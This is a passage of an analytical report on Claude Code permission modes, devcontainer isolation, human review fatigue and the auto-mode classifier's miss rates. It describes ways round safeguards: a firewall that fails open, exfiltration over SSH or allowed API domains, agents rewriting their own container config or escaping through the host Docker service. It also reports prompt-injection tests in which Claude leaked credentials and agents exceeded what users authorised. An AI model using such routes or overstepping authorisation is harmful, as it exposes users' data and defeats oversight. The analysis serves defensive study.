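| 100 Manual | 2,000 | 320 | 84% | 16.8 |
| 75 Manual, 25 bypass | 1,500 | 240 | 84% | 12.6 |
| 10 Manual, 65 auto, 25 bypass | 200 | 32 | 84% | 1.7 |

The percentage is the same in every row because sessions without prompts add nothing to either total. But the sandbox prevents about 90 percent fewer prompts in the last row than in the first.

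Anthropic's own staff, whose work produced the 84 percent figure, now use auto mode by default for all Claude Code work. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote in August that he and his team had used it exclusively for many months and that he "couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts," according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*. To repeat the original measurement, the company would have to switch staff back to a mode its developers have stopped using.

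In many auto mode sessions, sandboxed shell commands are no longer exempt from review. Since September 23, they have had to wait for the classifier's decision when the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers. In those sessions, the sandbox limits the damage if the classifier wrongly allows a command. That protection may be worth more than the prompts the sandbox used to prevent, but counting prompts doesn't measure it.

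Prompt counts are becoming less informative for another reason. On November 6, Anthropic added the setting `denyInsteadOfPrompting`, which refuses any action that would otherwise wait for the user and lets the agent continue. Users of this setting and users of bypass mode could both report almost no prompts, even though bypass mode allows nearly all the actions that this setting refuses.

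## Skip-permissions flags inside devcontainers

Some developers turn off permission prompts with the skip-permissions flag and run the whole agent in a container to limit the damage it can do. The agent can access the project folder but not the rest of the developer's disk, and a firewall restricts outgoing traffic. Anthropic publishes an example of this setup, the reference devcontainer, and wrote in May 2026 that it "exists precisely so that the agent can run unattended."

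### Anthropic's reference devcontainer

Anthropic's *Development containers* describes a setup of three files. `devcontainer.json` defines the mounted folders and the container's extra privileges, the `Dockerfile` installs Claude Code and the development tools, and `init-firewall.sh` restricts the network. A developer sets it up as follows:

1. Install VS Code and its Dev Containers extension.
2. Clone Anthropic's `claude-code` repository and open it in VS Code. (For another project, copy the `.devcontainer` folder into that project and adapt the `Dockerfile`.)
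3. Choose "Reopen in Container" and wait for the container to build.
4. Open a terminal in the container, run `claude` and sign in.
5. For an unattended run, start Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

The project folder is a live mount, so the agent's edits appear on the host immediately.

The firewall script blocks outgoing traffic by default and then makes exceptions. *init firewall*, a copy of the script from September 2025, allows connections to:

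- GitHub's web, API and git servers
- the npm package registry and Anthropic's API
- Sentry and Statsig, which provide error reporting and feature flags
- VS Code's extension marketplace and update servers
- the container's local network, which includes the host
- any server at all for SSH connections and domain name lookups

The last exception could let an agent use SSH to send files to a server not listed in the script. Anthropic may have tightened this rule since.

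The script looks up the permitted sites' IP addresses once, when it runs. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* points out that the firewall then filters by IP address instead of by name. A permitted site can become unreachable if its address changes, and an unlisted site can be reachable if it shares an address with a permitted one.

The script ends by checking that it can reach GitHub's API but not `example.com`. However, it starts blocking traffic only after looking up every permitted site. If one lookup fails in a fresh container, the script stops before it reaches the blocking rules, which can leave the network open.

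The same happens if the container lacks `NET_ADMIN`, one of two extra privileges the firewall needs. In *Sandboxing Your Agent in a DevContainer*, the blogger codingwithroby warns that the script then fails silently and creates "false confidence." The September copy of the script does exit with an error, but a developer who doesn't read the startup output could miss it.

### The conditions on the flag

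Anthropic tells users to isolate any session that uses the skip-permissions flag, but doesn't require this for auto mode. Claude Code doesn't check for a container, but on Linux and macOS it refuses to start with the flag as root unless it detects that it is in a sandbox. The first interactive session with the flag also shows a warning that the user must accept.

A project's own settings files can't turn on `bypassPermissions` mode, so cloning a hostile repository doesn't disable the prompts that way. Administrators can also forbid the mode.

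Anthropic has changed its advice on network access. In September 2025, it said the container's isolation and firewall rules together made the skip-permissions flag acceptable. It now cites the container and the non-root user, and recommends network limits as an additional safeguard. On a separate page, it recommends environments "without internet access." Taken literally, that would rule out the reference devcontainer, where the agent has to reach Anthropic's API to work.

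Claude Code still shows a few prompts when the flag is set, and these could interrupt an unattended run. If the agent tries to delete the home directory with `rm`, Claude Code waits two minutes for an answer, then refuses and lets the agent continue. After three unanswered prompts of this kind, it refuses immediately. A prompt from one of the user's own "ask" rules has no time limit, so it could hold up an overnight run until morning.

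The flag also removes the protection that other modes give to folders such as `.git`, `.vscode` and `.devcontainer`. An agent could therefore rewrite the files that define its own container, and the changes would take effect when the developer next rebuilt the container.

### The same number of prompts with or without a container

The date-parsing task shows the separate effects of the flag and the container. The table assumes that there are no stored allow rules, the firewall works, and the project is the only host folder mounted in the container.

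| Claude Code setup | Prompts | What a malicious test script could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, on the host | 4 | Anything the developer's account can reach |
| Manual with the shell sandbox in auto-allow, on the host | 3 at first, 1 once both domains are allowed | Most files for reading, the project and a temporary folder for writing, allowed domains |
| Manual, in the container | 4 | The project, the container's own files, the permitted network |
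| Skip-permissions flag, on the host | 0 | Anything the developer's account can reach |
| Skip-permissions flag, in the container | 0 | The project, the container's own files, the permitted network |

The flag removes all four prompts whether or not the agent runs in a container, and the container itself removes none, so a drop in prompts is not evidence of isolation. A company that moved its developers into containers and turned on the flag at the same time could truthfully report almost 100 percent fewer prompts, but the flag alone would have produced the same drop.

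In an internal test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among routine setup steps, told it to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. If Claude had been running in a container without the `~/.aws` folder, it would have had no credentials to send.

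An agent in the container can still read, change or delete the mounted project, read any credentials stored in the container, and send data out through the permitted network. Outside researchers reported an attack to Anthropic in which hidden instructions in a file made Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, upload a user's files to the attacker's account through `api.anthropic.com`. The reference firewall also allows connections to that domain.

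### Products and developers that combine the two

Several products start agents with permission prompts off inside a container or virtual machine. Docker (2026) advertises Docker Sandboxes as a way to run agents in "YOLO mode", a common name for running without approvals. Each agent gets a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the product supports Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and others. Docker claims that its sandboxes offer the strongest isolation available and that developers can leave an agent alone and return to passing tests and an open pull request. The announcement includes no measurements of permission prompts, sandbox escapes or usage.

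Some outside information on Docker's features comes from *SideKernel*, which compares similar sandboxes on 23 tests and ranks Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself highest. SideKernel's developer ran the tests, which check whether a feature exists but not how easy it is to use or whether the isolation can be broken.

The security firm Trail of Bits publishes a container for running Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode during security audits. The firm's *Claude Code in a devcontainer* recommends it for exploring untrusted repositories, whereas Anthropic says to use devcontainers only with trusted ones. The container protects the auditor's other files, but it leaves outgoing network access open by default, so hostile code could still get the agent to send the client's code elsewhere.

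DDEV, a tool for local web development, has an add-on that runs Claude Code behind a firewall with the skip-permissions flag on. Its documentation warns that the agent can still read the whole project, including the `.env` file where developers often keep passwords.

Individual developers describe similar setups. Codingwithroby used to approve every tool call on the host and now leaves the agent alone in a container for twenty minutes at a time. *Running Claude Code Without Guardrails*, by thebrandonwu, describes a script that builds the container and starts Claude Code with the flag in one command. Its claim of "zero risk" to the host machine is wrong because the container mounts the project from the host, so a planted build script like the one in Zed's example could later run on the host.

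Other well-known developers don't always use a container. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares the published accounts of four practitioners. Simon Willison calls a sandbox the only credible solution and says he hasn't seen documentation convincing enough to trust the ones built into coding agents. He also runs Claude Code and Codex without approvals when he is confident that no malicious instructions can reach the agent. Peter Steinberger gives his agent access to his whole projects folder and doesn't discuss any further limits. Armin Ronacher wants agents to leave room for human judgment but doesn't explicitly discuss sandboxing.

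These accounts show that some people find the practice useful. They can't show how common it is, because people who build an elaborate container are more likely to write about their setup than people who just use the flag.

### What surveys and public repositories add

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The environment in which the agent ran was one factor in their decisions about permissions, along with the risk and scope of the action, its fit with the task and their familiarity with the agent.

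*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Only 34 responses (19 percent) mentioned ways to limit the damage of mistakes, such as rollbacks, checkpoints and sandboxes, while 66 percent mentioned reliability. This suggests that a container alone wouldn't persuade most developers to stop supervising, although people may not think to mention one when they answer an open question.

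Permission settings in public repositories are a poor guide to the use of the flag. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from GitHub and found that 14.5 percent allowed any Python command and 2.6 percent allowed any command through the `bash` shell. Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so those who published them may be less careful than average.

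*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found broad execution rules in 67 of 2,660 repositories with agent setups, or 2.5 percent. But only 533 of the 2,660 had settings or hooks for the scanner to examine. Among those, the share was 12.6 percent, much closer to UpGuard's figure for Python.

Kapner and colleagues also corrected a mistake that may affect UpGuard's results. They initially counted rules that allow every `find` command, because `find` can run other programs. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code doesn't automatically approve that use of `find` under such a rule. UpGuard treats the same rule, present in 29 percent of its files, as a serious risk, though Claude Code may have behaved differently when UpGuard collected them.

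Neither study can show how many people use the flag, with or without a container. Allow rules have no effect in `bypassPermissions` mode, so a developer who always uses the flag has little reason to store any. The rules also look the same whether the agent runs on a laptop or in a locked-down container, where permission to run any Python command is much less dangerous.

A more useful study would search public repositories for devcontainer files and launch scripts that include the skip-permissions flag. It would miss private projects and flags typed by hand, but it could count the public projects set up to use the flag inside a devcontainer.

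### Why the 25 percent bypass share is neither safe nor unsafe use

No published source appears to report how many bypass-mode sessions run inside a container. Anthropic says that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode but doesn't say where they run, so anywhere from 0 to 25 percent of interactive sessions could be running with neither permission prompts nor a container.

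The *SideKernel* survey doesn't show how many bypass sessions run in a sandbox. If its 38 percent rate of sandbox use applied to them, about 10 of the 25 would. The actual rate could be higher if developers follow Anthropic's advice to use the flag only in isolation, or lower if those who turn off prompts out of impatience are the least willing to set up a container. The survey's author recruited respondents through his own network, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech, and describes the results as anecdotal.

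The number of containers still wouldn't show whether the sessions were safe. A container with open network access and the developer's home directory mounted does little to protect that developer's files. A bypass session on a spare laptop with no credentials may carry little risk even without a container.

Anthropic could probably count at least some of these sessions. Claude Code already checks whether it is running in a recognized sandbox before it lets the root account use the flag, so it could record the result of a similar check along with the approval mode.

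### Why people might give up the container

Using the skip-permissions flag inside a devcontainer means taking time to set up and maintain the container. Adam Warski, a software developer, considered running the flag on his own machine "out of the question," but it took him a couple of hours to get a container working that started Claude Code with the flag. The method also requires an editor that supports devcontainers, which plain Vim doesn't.

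Users also have to sign in again each time they rebuild the container, because by default a rebuild deletes the home directory and the login stored there. Anthropic recommends keeping this data in a separate storage volume. The May 2026 instructions gave only the volume, but the current ones add an environment variable, because Claude Code keeps account details in a file outside the folder that the volume preserves. If several projects share one volume, an agent misled by one project may be able to read the session history of the others. The reference devcontainer avoids this by giving each project its own volume.

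Moving files and tools into the container also takes work. Respondents to the *SideKernel* survey found sharing files between the host and the sandbox cumbersome, and some had to set up their shell, tools and logins again. Local MCP servers need their programs installed in the container, and remote ones need their domains allowed through the firewall.

The September 2025 firewall script allows the npm registry but not the main registry for Python packages, so a Python developer has to edit it before the agent can install anything new. In Manual mode, Claude Code's shell sandbox prompts the user about a new domain, but the firewall rejects the connection, and the agent has to find another way or leave the task unfinished. Docker logs the hosts that its sandboxes have blocked and allowed, which helps the developer find the missing entry afterwards.

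A sandbox may also fail to start inside a container. Claude Code's shell sandbox on Linux relies on bubblewrap, which needs permissions that ordinary containers usually don't grant. Anthropic offers the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting for this case, but it provides less protection. Without it, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the inner sandbox. In Manual mode, the developer would notice because the prompts for shell commands come back. With the skip-permissions flag on, commands run without prompts whether or not the sandbox works, so the warning is the only sign that it is missing.

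Projects that use Docker have a related problem, because the agent needs to start containers from inside its own. Docker explains that giving the agent access to the host's Docker service exposes that service, and that running a second Docker inside the container requires privileged access. Docker has an interest in pointing this out, because each of its microVMs comes with a separate Docker service, but the problem is real. A developer who shares the host's service gives an unsupervised agent a way out of the container.

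## Whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic put the share at 93 percent in early 2026 and at 97 percent in August. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

### The approval rate of a perfect reviewer

Many users may well click through prompts by reflex, and Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that they do, but the rate can't establish it. If 3 percent of requests deserve refusal, a reviewer who read every prompt and made no mistakes would also approve 97 percent. High approval rates can also occur without fatigue. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the reviewer model denied only about 1 percent of requests.

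The rejection rate combines three quantities. Let *p* be the share of requests that deserve refusal, *d* the share of those that the user refuses, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that the user also refuses. Then

rejection rate = pd + (1 − p)f

One published number can't determine three unknowns, and very different reviewers can have the same approval rate:

| Invented reviewer, 1,000 requests | Deserve refusal | Caught | Acceptable requests refused | Approval rate |
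|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, makes no mistakes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 3 percent at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Misses most of many bad requests | 150 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches the only bad request, sometimes prefers another approach | 1 | 1 | 29 | 97% |

The rise in approvals from 93 to 97 percent is also hard to interpret. Rejections fell by more than half, from 7 percent to 3 percent. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer objectionable commands, and some of the users who rejected the most may have moved to auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say which period or users the new figure covers.

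Users reject 39 percent of plans, so they don't approve everything by habit. But a plan contains many decisions, and an objection to any of them is a reason to reject it. If a plan has 16 steps and a user objects to each with a probability of 3 percent, the same as for a permission prompt, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39 percent. A user could read plans and prompts with equal care and still reject them at these different rates.

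To measure attention, a researcher has to plant a request that deserves refusal and record who refuses it.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

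The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it allowed. These counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
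| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 143 commands, including 6 that auto mode did not block, so both blocked 137. Auto mode's 937 minus the 800 that only it blocked gives the same number. Neither blocked the remaining 110.

The testers would have added little as a second check after auto mode. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (5 percent), which would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. They stopped 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked. The difference is probably too large to be chance, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

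With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6 percent by only about 2 points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as developers do at work. They weren't working in their own codebases or on real projects, so they had no stake in the outcome, and someone who wants to finish a paid session has little reason to study each prompt. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made detection easier. In real work, a harmful command may look like a sensible next step.

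The testers had nothing at stake, so they probably caught dangerous commands less often than developers working on a production system would. But developers would have to catch them more than six times as often as the testers did to match the classifier.

There is more reason to doubt the classifier's 89 percent than the testers' 13.6 percent. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the testers saw variations on 20 commands, the classifier's score is effectively based on only 20 cases. A classifier that blocked everything would also have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment.

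Anthropic also stood to benefit from a large gap. It designed the classifier, paid for the study and published the result in the post that announced the new default. The post doesn't include the commands or the data an outsider would need to check the result.

### From 17 percent to 5 over a long session

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5 percent, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' overall rate of 13.6 percent is much closer to the early rate, so most of them probably saw the dangerous command well before their fiftieth prompt.

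This is fairly direct evidence of confirmation fatigue in a coding agent. In May, Anthropic had cited only the 93 percent approval rate to support the claim.

Another possible explanation for the decline is that the testers who saw a dangerous prompt late were less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Even if it did, only people who reached 50 prompts could see one that late, and people who approve quickly may reach 50 sooner. Suppose careful testers stop half of all dangerous commands, however long the session lasts, and hurried testers stop none. If careful testers make up 34 percent of the early group and 10 percent of the late group, detection falls from 17 to 5 percent even though no one gets tired.

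Anthropic could separate the two explanations by looking only at testers whose sessions passed 50 prompts and comparing those who saw the dangerous command early with those who saw it late. If the command's position was random and the late group still did worse, the likely cause would be how long the session had already run.

Even at the start of a session, testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason. The testers may have learned to ignore such prompts before the study, trusted the test environment, or failed to understand the commands.

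### Better detection when dangerous requests are common

People did much better in two smaller studies of agents that handle everyday or office tasks. In Yan's study, participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of the actions that went beyond their request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review requests from agents that handle email, documents and purchasing. Those who saw an ordinary prompt rejected 45 percent of the unsafe requests.

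| Reviewers | Requests that deserved refusal | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 planted in each session | 14% |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |

People who see a bad request every second or third time have a reason to keep looking for more. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary their frequency. The three studies also differ in their tasks and in what counts as a bad request, so rarity may explain only part of the gap. But a developer's day is more like the testers' session than a series of requests in which half are malicious, so the two higher figures are probably too optimistic for coding agents.

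People don't always approve unrequested actions out of inattention. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't requested but may have welcomed. Only 7 let it post publicly that they were traveling. Excluding the airport call, this group blocked 68 percent of the unrequested actions.

Prompts can also lead people to approve actions they had ruled out. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how they wanted the assistant to handle sample actions. In the group that wrote its own rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for unrequested actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

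### Prompts that leave out the relevant facts

Even a careful reader can approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the prompt doesn't show that the agent一copied raw rows into the file.

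The study tested four versions of the prompt, with 20 volunteers per version making 12 decisions each, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
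| The user's original limits and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the prompt states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the user can open the events that statement is based on. Volunteers approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with this prompt as with the short description, though they took twice as long and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

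Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95 percent credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The groups were small, and the researchers hadn't preregistered their analysis.

Coding agents have the same problem with commands such as `python3 setup.py`. Reducing the number of prompts can't help much with these commands, because the user still lacks the information needed to judge the prompts that remain.

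### What developers report about their own reading

Developers describe their own attention more favorably than the experiment does. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions:

- 48 percent said they read requests carefully.
- 34 percent said they skim them.
- 21 percent said they approve by default.
- 34 percent said they had become less careful over time.

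These answers depend on how the question is worded. Later in the survey, 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, and only 25 percent said their attention was limited or had declined. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the 34 percent who admitted to becoming less careful is an underestimate. The respondents were also volunteers, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

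The survey and the experiment don't necessarily contradict each other, because people can read a command carefully and still miss what is wrong with it. If 48 percent of Anthropic's testers had read carefully and the others had caught nothing, the careful readers would have blocked about 28 percent of the dangerous commands.

In the interviews, one developer described being concerned about permissions at first but said they "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Of the respondents, 77 percent check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64 percent do so when a request is unexpected. This is reasonable as long as dangerous requests look unusual.

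Working in a sandbox can also make people less attentive. Three of the 18 interviewees said they pay less attention in a controlled environment, and 82 percent of survey respondents said they are more likely to grant permission there. Granting permission more readily makes sense if the command will stay inside the sandbox, but many of the prompts that remain after sandboxing are requests to leave it.

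### From 50 prompts to 8

If a sandbox removed 84 percent of prompts, as in Anthropic's internal use, a session with 50 prompts would have 8. If detection followed the testers' curve, a developer late in the session would then catch closer to 17 percent of dangerous commands than 5 percent. A rise from 5 to 17 percent would more than triple detection, but the developer would still miss 83 of every 100 dangerous commands, down from 95.

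Cursor's 40 percent reduction would leave 30 prompts. Anthropic has published only the two ends of the curve, so there is no good basis for estimating how often people would catch dangerous commands at 30 prompts.

The move from 5 toward 17 percent is an extrapolation, because the experiment didn't compare people with and without a sandbox. Several things could make the real gain smaller or larger:

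- The remaining prompts are different. A request for an unfamiliar host or for a command to run outside the sandbox may attract more attention than the fiftieth test run, but it may also be harder to judge.
- Time may matter more than the number of prompts. If testers did worse because they had worked for hours, a developer who works equally long with fewer prompts would be just as tired.
- Habits last longer than a session. A developer who has approved thousands of prompts over several months may start the day with worse detection than a tester in a new environment.
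- People may give the agent longer tasks once it interrupts them less, which brings some of the prompts back.

In Yan's study, automated review removed nearly half of the prompts without visibly improving decisions on the rest, though 18 prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue.

A sandbox is likely to prevent more harm by containing dangerous commands than by making developers more attentive. Suppose an agent proposes 10 dangerous commands late in long sessions. Without a sandbox, a developer who catches 5 percent of them lets 9.5 run, on average. If a sandbox makes 6 of the 10 harmless and the other 4 need permission to run outside it, the same developer lets 3.8 run outside. If better attention raises the detection rate to 17 percent, that falls to 3.3. Containment accounts for 5.7 of the 6.2 commands prevented, and better attention for 0.5.

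Fewer prompts could also improve decisions by leaving users time to read more detailed ones. At the median times that Hossain and colleagues measured, 50 short prompts take almost 14 minutes, while 8 prompts that state the consequence take less than 5. A vendor could therefore give users much more information per prompt and still save them time. Nobody appears to have tested fewer, more detailed prompts in a coding agent.

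### Harm in flagged sessions with and without manual approval

Experiments with planted commands show whether people notice danger, but not how much harm follows when commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic has some evidence on this from real Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It examined only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis.

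A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a reversible local action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Manual approval also had the higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

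Both percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. The ranking could reverse if that share differed:

| Invented example | Sessions | Flagged | Serious unrequested harm | Harmful per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100,000 | 1,000 | 6.3% of flagged | 63 |
| Auto mode, flagged equally often | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2.4% of flagged | 24 |
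| Auto mode, flagged three times as often | 100,000 | 3,000 | 2.4% of flagged | 72 |

Auto mode sessions might attract more flags simply because they run longer. The flags also miss any harm that the pipeline didn't recognize.

Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have done different work. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If users follow that advice, manual sessions include more work where an agent can delete production data, so they would have more serious harm even if manual approval and auto mode were equally safe.

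Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's grades, or whether approving a prompt counts as asking for an action. If it doesn't count, some of the 6.3 percent may be risks that users knowingly accepted. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of sessions in each group, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

The comparison shows that manual approval fails to stop some serious harm, but not that developers can safely remove all checks, because a classifier still reviews most commands in auto mode. Anthropic gives no harm rate for sessions in `bypassPermissions` mode, which have no such reviewer, although a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. It also gives no rate for sandboxed sessions with automatic approval, where the operating system limits commands but nothing reviews them.

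A separate test did include runs with neither a human nor a classifier. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios 10 times each. The share of attacks that succeeded was:

| | No reviewer | Classifier as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Newest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

How much harm a reviewer can prevent depends on how often the model attempts something harmful. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools instead of either company's, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The test also didn't measure accidental damage, which can happen without an attacker.

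### How often auto mode misses a dangerous action

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it tested the classifier on 52 real actions by agents that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed about 9 of them, or 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The classifier also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

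The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Because the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, it can't provide a fair comparison with human reviewers.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user may ask the agent to "clean up the PR" without meaning to allow a force push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment with testers suggests that few people stay this careful for long, but those who do may lose protection by switching to auto mode.

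An independent test found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in auto mode. The agent had to delete old git branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each task had a fixed list of what the user had authorized, and similar items nearby were off limits. For example, the user might authorize canceling one stale job for ticket 4812 but not the jobs for ticket 4819.

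The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe under the researchers' rules, and auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 (81 percent). A second model applied the rules to each action, and a human who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
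| File edits it didn't review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Part of the difference between 17 and 81 percent comes from file edits. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, on the assumption that the developer can check the changes later. In this test, files in the project folder represented the jobs and services. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it removed the job from the file instead. Real projects seldom represent live systems in editable files, so this gap probably matters less in ordinary programming.

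Even without the edits, the classifier missed 70 percent, mostly because the task was much harder. Ji and colleagues designed permitted and forbidden targets to look alike. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not their output, which protects it from hostile text. If the user refers to a range of tickets, the classifier may lack the information to identify which jobs belong to someone else. It also blocked nearly a third of the safe actions it reviewed, compared with 0.4 percent of actions in Anthropic's ordinary traffic.

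The two miss rates therefore describe different kinds of work, as Ji and colleagues emphasize. The 17 percent figure is a better guide to the kind of overreach that Anthropic's employees noticed, while the 81 percent figure suggests that the classifier often misses dangerous actions when requests are vague and involve shared systems. Both figures are also out of date, because Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether a git command would discard uncommitted work. In a later test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, these and other changes reduced the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks from 12 to 7 percent.

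Ji and colleagues also ran their tasks with the same model in `bypassPermissions` mode, which has no reviewer. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely in that mode and 42 with the classifier. With the classifier, safe completions rose from 14 to 19 of 32 for tasks that involved restarting services, didn't change for branches or jobs, and fell by one for stored files. No people reviewed these requests, so the test can't show whether an attentive developer would have stopped more of them.
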